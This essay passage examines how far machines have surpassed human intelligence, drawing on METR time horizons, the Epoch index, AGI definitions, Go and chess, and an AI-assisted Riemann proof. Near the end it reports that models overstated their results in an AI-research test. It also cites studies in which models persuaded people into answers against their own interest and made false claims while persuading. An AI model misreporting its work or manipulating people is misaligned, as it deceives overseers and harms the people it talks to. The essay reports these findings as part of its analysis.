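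Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence, for readers who, like Kelly, doubt that it is a single thing. This version needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities we care about that rise with it. This is an improvement, but it still depends on amounts of ability, because a machine that is 10 per cent better at programming must be able to create a programmer at least 10 per cent better than the ones its predecessor could create. It isn't obvious what "10 per cent better at programming" means.

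Chalmers supports step 2 by comparing Turing with an average human. He says the relatively small difference between them made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Forecasters disagree about whether that difference is small.

### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, thinks the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is very small. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, he describes two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the village idiot on the left to Einstein on the right. In Yudkowsky's version, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left, and the line continues far beyond them. When he showed his version at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter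 told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky compares how brains are designed. Einstein's brain and the village idiot's have the same parts, and a chimpanzee's brain differs from both much more than they differ from each other. Hofstadter may have been thinking of what Einstein achieved. Forecasters need a third measure, which is how much work or time engineers need to get a machine from one level to the other, and brain design is a poor guide to that.

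Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why using the example of a yard full of rocket cars. The cars all have the same design, but some barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank, which could be fixed in an afternoon. Someone who has built a slow car of a different design can't expect to make it fast so quickly, because it lacks the design that makes the others fast. Similarly, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but machines surpassed dead brains long ago and did not quickly reach the level of living ones. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, we would see that variation however hard it was to design a better mind.

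The research group AI Impacts looked for evidence in machines' past performance. Its *The range of human intelligence* describes gradual progress across human levels in several games. Two later studies, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), dated the stages more carefully. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a standard collection of photographs to study image recognition.

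| Task | From | To | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur | World class | About 40 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess ratings show how progress looks on a good interval scale, because the difference between two players' Elo ratings determines their expected scores. A player who is 400 points ahead should take about 91 per cent of the points, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 800 or 2,800 and 2,400. Machines rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a rise of 47 points a year since 2006. The early ratings are rough, and human and computer ratings are not perfectly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that progress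 sped up or slowed down near the human level.

These results show that machines do not always cross the human range quickly. They are weaker evidence about other tasks, because most of the data come from board games. Image recognition looks more like Yudkowsky's drawing, since machines took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to reach that of a trained one. The speed also depends on investment, so a field that receives ten times as much money may cross the same range much faster.

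Yudkowsky later conceded on X that he had underestimated the distance, but added that AI had crossed it in less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history. That is about five years, which is short on the scale he drew, though long for anyone who expected a few weeks. None of this tests the other half of his claim, that there is a great deal of room above Einstein, and AI Impacts didn't try to estimate how much there is.

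### From animals to people to machines

Forecasters often argue that there is room above human intelligence by comparing people with animals. People have gone into space and no other species has come close, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide. It would be a strange coincidence if humans were at the top of it.

The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* questions how much more intelligent humans are than other animals. Only humans have complex language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If people were otherwise only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, that would explain why only humans build spacecraft just as well as a larger gap would. A person without language couldn't build one either, and nobody knows what orangutans with language might have done in a few hundred thousand years. A species can gain language only once,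 so we couldn't expect a second jump of the same size. The post concludes that we might end up with AI geniuses but not AI gods.

A commenter replied that machines can have the advantage of language in a stronger form. Teaching a student everything an outstanding scientist knows takes years and often fails, but anyone can copy a program exactly. Another commenter suggested that a genius running 10,000 times as fast on 10,000 computers would be close enough to a god. The post's author largely accepted that machines would become far more powerful, but distinguished that from each machine being far more intelligent.

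The post is openly speculative, and its figure of one and a half is not based on any measurement. It still weakens the argument from animals, because libraries may account for much of the gap between apes and people. It does not weaken the other premise, that human brains were probably the first good enough to produce a technological civilisation and there is no reason why they should also be the best.

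### Measuring machines in human hours

Older forecasters had to draw their scales freehand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now measures models against the time people take to do the same work:

1. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR records how long the successful ones take.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The length of task at which the chance is 50 per cent is the model's *time horizon*.

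A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how forecasters use the figure. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low.

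The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) noted in February that people needed eight hours or less for most of the original tasks, and that models had nearly exhausted even a larger set. As Understanding AI explains, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper bound on its time horizon. Item response theory has the same problem with a person who answers every question correctly. The results also became more sensitive to how they were modelled. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

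METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that called for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A single time horizon can't show this difference, because a model can have a very long horizon for programming but a short one for deciding what is worth programming.

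Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given amount does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the time horizon can keep doubling at a steady rate even when the rate at which models improve has changed.

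A great advantage of hours as a unit is that they don't stop at the best human, but they become harder to use as tasks get longer. METR has to rely more on estimated human times for long tasks, because few people will spend months on a test. A 12-hour horizon would reach 80,000 hours, about a working life, in fewer than 13 doublings, or a little over four years at four months per doubling. Nobody can do a longer task alone, so the unit would then have to be a team's labour, and a hundred people working for a year are not equivalent to one person working for a hundred years. A task that no team could do would have no human time, so it couldn't be placed on the scale.

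### An index without people on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, rates AI models without comparing them to humans. It collects their results on dozens of benchmarks and fits a statistical model much like Rasch's, with an extra number for how sharply success on each benchmark rises with ability. The AI models don't all have to take the same tests, because one that took an old benchmark can be linked to one that took a new benchmark if both also took a third.

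Epoch fixes the unit of its index by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. The index doesn't depend on human abilities, so it still works when models surpass us, but we can't tell from a score whether they have. It stops working when models get nearly everything right on every benchmark, and Epoch then has to add harder ones. Google DeepMind also keeps an internal index of its own models' capabilities, but outsiders can't check how it works.

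METR studied the speed of progress at the AI company Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's models had gained points on Epoch's index at roughly double the earlier rate.

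Saying that progress is "twice as fast" treats the index as an interval scale, on which a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down. This holds in Epoch's statistical model in the sense that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. But another model could stretch or squeeze the upper part of the scale and still rank every AI in the same order. METR also considered other evidence from inside the company, which makes the doubling more convincing than if it came from the index alone.

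### Human performance as the finishing line

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the milestone forecasters mention most. Definitions differ, but nearly all of them use human performance as the mark.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines levels of AI performance by comparison with people. A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The top level, "superhuman", is for systems that outperform everyone. Like IQ scores, these levels rank performance relative to other people but don't measure how far apart the ranks are. They also don't distinguish between degrees of superhuman ability, so a machine slightly better than every human and one as far above us as we are above ants would both be at the top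 level.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a fixed standard instead of a percentile, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided human thinking into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total, and scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the areas could have been weighted differently. A system that could not store new memories could still score 90 per cent, but it would be about as hard to employ as a brilliant person with severe amnesia.

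Demis Hassabis sets a much higher standard. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that, at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He thought current systems were "nowhere near" it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI was already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. They disagree partly about AI itself and partly about whether a machine has to match a well-educated adult or Einstein, who are far apart on most scales.

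### Twice as far above the best

Forecasters who look beyond AGI need a way to describe machines better than any person. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a forecasting model whose later milestones are defined as multiples of the gaps in ability between people. A system counts as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

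This is much more definite than "vastly", and it doesn't require anyone to have met the higher mind, but its meaning depends on the scale. AI Impacts notes that the fastest sprinters run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre ones. Suppose their times are 10 and 20 seconds, and a third runner is ahead of the fastest by twice as much as the fastest is ahead of the mediocre one. If we measure in seconds, the gap between the first two is 10, so the third runner would have to finish 10 seconds before starting. If we measure in metres per second, the gap is 5, and the third runner would take 5 seconds. If each doubling of speed counts as one step, the third runner would take 2.5 seconds.

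In chess, Elo ratings settle which scale to use. Professional level is around 2,200 and the highest human rating is 2,882, a gap of 682 points. To be superintelligent at chess, a program would need to exceed the best human by twice that gap, which means a rating of about 4,246. The best program in 2020 fell short at 3,558, about one gap above the best human, even though we would expect that human to take only 2 per cent of the points against it. Nobody knows whether even perfect play would earn 4,246. Skills such as scientific judgment or persuasion have no equivalent of an Elo rating, so forecasters have to rely on intuition to decide what counts as twice the gap.

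### What a date needs

The project's nearer milestones don't have this problem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. To decide whether that has happened, it is enough to know which the company would prefer. The update's "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" has to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so identifying one takes a list of tasks and a ranking on each.

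Predicting *when* something will happen is harder. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They extended several different trends:

| What they extended | When the milestone arrives |
| --- | --- |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster staff say AI makes their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
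| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in software research for each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, which is some reassurance, but the methods are not independent because they draw on much the same recent evidence, a good part of it from Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the speed-up that METR then reported below 4 per cent.

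Forecasters can predict a date without an interval scale, because redrawing a graph with different spacing can turn a straight line into a curve but doesn't change the day it crosses the milestone. They do need the trend to continue, and the choice of scale affects which continuation looks natural. For example, the figure rose from 5 hours to 12 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. Adding another 7 hours every two and a half months gives 40 hours ten months later, while multiplying by 2.4 each time gives about 400. The long record of doublings favours multiplying, but it can't guarantee that the pattern will hold for tasks nobody has tried.

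To forecast that machines will beat the best people at every task on a list, forecasters need only the list and a way to rank performance on each task. To forecast the date, they also need a stable trend. They need a scale with equal steps when they claim that progress has doubled in speed, or that a machine will be twice as far above Einstein as he was above his colleagues. Such claims do the most to suggest that human intelligence is very limited, but they rely on equal steps, which are the weakest part of the measurements.

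### Hanson, Chollet and Thorstad

Some critics object to the word "intelligence" itself. The economist Robin Hanson parodied the intelligence explosion in a 2011 blog post about a "betterness explosion", in which someone discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to become better at improving things, and soon outdoes the rest of the world. Nobody expects this, because a better sofa and a better phone have little in common. Hanson suspected that "intelligence", like "betterness", covers many separate useful features that people have to improve one at a time.

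Hanson had already debated this at length with Yudkowsky, in exchanges collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the question as one about growth, asking how much a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. That shifts the dispute from what intelligence is to how large those gains are, which evidence might settle. The evidence since then has gone against Hanson in one respect. Developers who train larger models on more data usually see them improve on most benchmarks at once, which is part of the reason for the strong general factor among AI models, and nobody has found anything similar for sofas and phones.

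Chollet made a different argument against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and that much of ours lies outside our brains, in tools, books and institutions. He added that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things, so a better brain alone might not either. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but he said it progresses at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

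The point about brains is weaker for machines that can read all the books and use all the tools. Chollet's example of science is better, but the feedback in it is incomplete, because science has never produced scientists with better brains. A machine that redesigns itself would complete the feedback by producing a better designer. The example also needs an interval scale. To say that science moves at a steady rate, we have to decide how many ordinary discoveries equal the discovery of DNA's structure, which is no easier than deciding how many village idiots equal Einstein.

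The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed case against rapid growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated, for example, that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings.

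Diminishing returns are a serious objection to Chalmers's second step, but the chess example is weaker than it looks. A steady gain of 43 points a year is linear on the Elo scale, but it multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by about 1.28 each year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't tell from the record of computer chess alone whether intelligence grows slowly or explodes.

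Direct evidence about returns would be more useful than either description. According to Mowshowitz, METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would keep progress from accelerating further. This counts against Thorstad's view, though it covers only one company over a short period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outside readers have to take much of the case on trust.

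## How far above human performance have machines reached?

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but machines already outperform every human at some tasks. Their performance on those tasks provides the higher benchmark that, according to the standard argument, is missing. Their lead varies greatly by field, and in some fields they may not have one.

### Go and chess

Long before computers played Go well, professional players suspected that their own play was far from perfect. The Japanese champion Hideyuki Fujisawa said that if the god of Go knew a hundred things about the game, he knew perhaps five or six. Players also liked to discuss how large a handicap they would need against such a god. A common answer was about three extra stones, placed on the board before play starts.

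Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but lost 4–1. The following year DeepMind published an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. That is about 1,500 points above the best human players, so a top professional should win about one game in 5,600 against it. This estimate is uncertain because most of the games used to calculate the rating were between programs.

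Handicap games measure the gap more directly. In 2018 the Chinese company Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, a two-stone handicap and beat him. In 2019 Lee won one game and lost one against the Korean program HanDol with the same handicap. So the best humans seem to need two or three stones against a strong program, which is close to what earlier top players thought they would need against a god. Programs still make mistakes, so the gap between the best humans and perfect play must be larger, but nobody knows by how much.

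In the 1920s the world champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that the leading masters understood chess so well that they would soon draw nearly all their games, and he proposed a bigger board with two new kinds of piece. He overestimated the masters, since a modern program would beat any of them almost every time. Two equal players can draw game after game because neither can exploit the other's mistakes. His prediction does fit today's programs, which draw so often that organisers of computer championships make them start from positions that favour one side.

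In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth tried to estimate the rating of a perfect chess player. They used a program to measure how much players of different ratings lose through inferior moves, then extrapolated the trend to zero loss. This gave a rating of roughly 3,600, about 700 points above the highest any human has reached and very near the ratings of the best programs of 2020. I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, because it depends on the program's evaluation of each move, and a stronger program would detect errors that this one missed.

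Human Go players have also improved since machines overtook them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. By this measure, human play hardly improved for decades, then clearly improved once superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had never been recorded before, and these new moves were better than those of earlier years.

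A program judges the players in this study, so those who merely copied programs would score well. Copying them well is still a real improvement, because programs win. In 2015, professionals had reached only the limit of what they had thought of trying, like the student who thought he could never repeat more digits. Yet someone could have cited more than sixty years of nearly flat results as evidence that they had reached the human limit.

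Some of what the programs have learned can be deliberately taught to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample is tiny, but it's hard to see how any of them could have improved if the ideas had been beyond human understanding.

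The programs also have odd weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for positions that the Go program KataGo misjudges. This revealed that KataGo often misses threats to a large ring-shaped group of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 games out of 15 against a KataGo-based program in 2023. So even in Go, where machines seem furthest ahead, an average lead of 1,500 points did not mean that the machine played better in every kind of position.

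### Two-hundred-year-old ciphers

In autumn 2026, people began using general-purpose AI models to read historical ciphers that nobody had solved. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story published in The Straits Times, reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter that Napoleon had ordered in 1809, which took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

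The key to a cipher, for example, is easier to check than to find. If each letter of a French message is replaced by another letter, there are about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but anyone who reads French can recognise the right one because it makes the message readable. People fully understand the solution once the machine has found it, so these results show a limit on how fast and how patiently people search.

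They may not reveal much of a limit even there. An obscure military letter can stay unread for two centuries because only a few hobbyists looked at it. We'd want to know that many capable people had tried hard to solve a problem before saying it was beyond people.

### The Riemann hypothesis

That was true of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a pattern in the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. If the pattern holds, a standard formula gives the number of primes below any large number with only a small error. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula's answer is about 38,000 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at that size is less than about 1.1 million, with a corresponding limit for every larger number. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years.

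On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis alone in August but produced a related result instead.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler "toy" problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes. He was most amazed by Claude's suggestion to repeat one construction in a chain about √X times for a sum over numbers up to X, which is a thousand times when X is a million. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it.

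Commentators disagree about how much credit the machine deserves. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Marcus seems right about this proof, and Yates about where AI is heading. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of the proof with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

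The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

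Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. According to the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in October that AI still couldn't touch the problem, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. These were well-informed people, but they had little evidence except a record of failures, and people can't tell from past failures how far out of reach a problem is.

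### Search or understanding?

A machine can find a result that people failed to find but can still understand. In July 2026 Alpöge used another Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about systems of polynomials. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof. People had been looking in the wrong places, or not for long enough, but they could follow the disproof once it was found.

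At one minute a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need about 142 years to read the 17 million lines of the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that even the version in ordinary mathematical prose would have run to about 60,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

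But the proof is quickly getting shorter. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a new version five days after the announcement. Its readable edition has 300,000 lines and its compact edition has 76,000. Reading them at the same speed would take two and a half years and under eight months, respectively. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (December 2, 2026) gives a short derivation with one bound left to establish.

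Much of what put the proof out of reach was its length, and machines are helping to shorten it. After two weeks, it is far too early to tell how well people will come to understand it. If students are learning a fifty-page proof in ten years, mathematicians before 2026 will have lacked speed, breadth or luck. If the best number theorists still cannot explain why the theorem holds after decades of work, McGinn's supporters will have a much better example than consciousness.

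Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's. A proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and a machine that has read the literature of every field can search more widely than any person. To illustrate, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps connect different fields. These numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and he sorted the steps automatically, using the names of files and results.

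I find the comparison with Deep Blue only half convincing. Even at Deep Blue's speed, nobody could have listed 17-million-line proofs until one worked, so Claude must have had some way of judging which lines of argument were promising. We call that ability mathematical insight when a person has it. But guessing well where to look is still part of searching, and Claude may be no better than Buzzard at explaining why the theorem is true.

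The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp, share and check for themselves. By that standard, machines have not yet surpassed people here, because the task isn't finished. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want. Grant Sanderson similarly proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities credit new explanations much as they credit new proofs. But before November, anyone asked to name a feat beyond all living mathematicians might have said "prove the Riemann hypothesis", and would not have added "in a way that I can follow". Adding that condition now would change the test after seeing the result.

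### Are people near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think games are a misleading guide to other tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that relatively few real-world tasks involve human limits severe enough for AI to far surpass us, as it did in chess. At some tasks, people already do about as well as possible, because the remaining errors come from chance. As examples, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

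The arithmetic of forecasting shows how such a ceiling could exist. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the score will on average be

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecaster can reduce the first part, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70 per cent chance. Someone who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster.

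The "real chance" of an event, however, depends on what the forecaster knows. Spectators can predict a coin toss only half the time, but a computer with a fast camera could track the spinning coin and be right much more often. Since the 1980s, useful weather forecasts have extended roughly one day further ahead per decade, mostly because of better data and larger computers, and much of what meteorologists now predict would once have looked like chance. A machine that reads more than any person, or combines what it reads better, may therefore have a lower floor on its forecasting error than we do.

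*ForecastBench*, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and language models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had an average difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

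If machines matched the best human teams, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect them to stop somewhere near that level. Continued improvement at the same rate afterwards would count against them. Neither machines nor human forecasters are infallible, as the Riemann proof shows. Mowshowitz describes a test in which Claude gave the proof a 0.05 per cent chance of appearing within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. One surprise can't show that a forecaster is bad, since unlikely things do happen, but the human forecasters' date of 2035 doesn't suggest that they were close to the limit of forecasting accuracy either.

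There is already some evidence against a human ceiling on persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer a quiz correctly while someone tried to influence them by chat. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers gave the answer the model argued for about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the human persuaders. They earned less when the model argued for wrong answers, so it persuaded them to act against their own interests. The stakes were small and the human persuaders were members of the public, so a champion debater or a professional fraudster might have matched the model. But the model dates from 2024, and much stronger ones exist now.

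A much larger experiment suggests that machines had room to improve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims, which a scrupulous human persuader would avoid.

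### Tasks without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

So far, machines have set a higher benchmark mainly in fields where people could already state a standard that they failed to meet. A game ends in a win or a loss, Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and a deciphered letter is either readable or gibberish. Developers can let a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reinforce whatever works. Nobody can do the same for a research programme or a foreign policy, where good judges disagree and the results may take years. We would find it hardest to recognise a higher mind in the fields where we most need one to show us what we're missing.

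Machines fell short of human performance in a test of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

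In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

These failures show that the best models of mid-2026 did not exceed researchers at everything, but they are less informative about how far below people the models were. Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded. Other researchers looked for improvements that year and found nothing as good, and most of them would presumably also have scored well below 100 per cent on the same test. Getting 15 per cent of a breakthrough may therefore be a decent result for an individual, even if it is a poor one for a field. Kirgis and colleagues' test has only two questions, which is too few to estimate a success rate. The overstated reports are a separate worry from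 the low scores, because a researcher who can't tell that an idea has failed will have trouble finding a better one.

### Whose intelligence is it?

People built all these machines, so one could argue that human intelligence has surpassed itself. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, offers some support for this view. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. By the same reasoning, Claude may have been part of Alpöge's mind.

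Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it and accepted, whereas Claude gave Alpöge ideas he had never had and arguments he could not yet follow. If we still count that as Alpöge's own thinking, it's hard to see what a machine could ever do that we would not count as human. The claim that people remain unsurpassed would then be true by definition, and as uninformative as Feuerbach's claim that the species is perfect.

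A more useful test is whether the machine does worse without a person. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament for any combination of people and computers, and two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The winners were better at deciding which program to trust and what to make it examine, so a person still added something then. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner who overrules one will usually make the move worse. Chess programs have therefore surpassed us by this test, regardless of who built them. The Riemann proof does not meet it if Marcus is right that Claude needed Alpöge. The OpenAI results that came from a single prompt are an intermediate case, because people chose the problems.

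A defender of human intelligence can still point out that the machines built on human work. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the number theory of the past fifty years in the Riemann proof, nearly all of it done by people. That is a fair point about credit, but Wiles also relied on other people's mathematics, and nobody says he therefore did no better than they did. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case because it was given only the rules and no human games to learn from.

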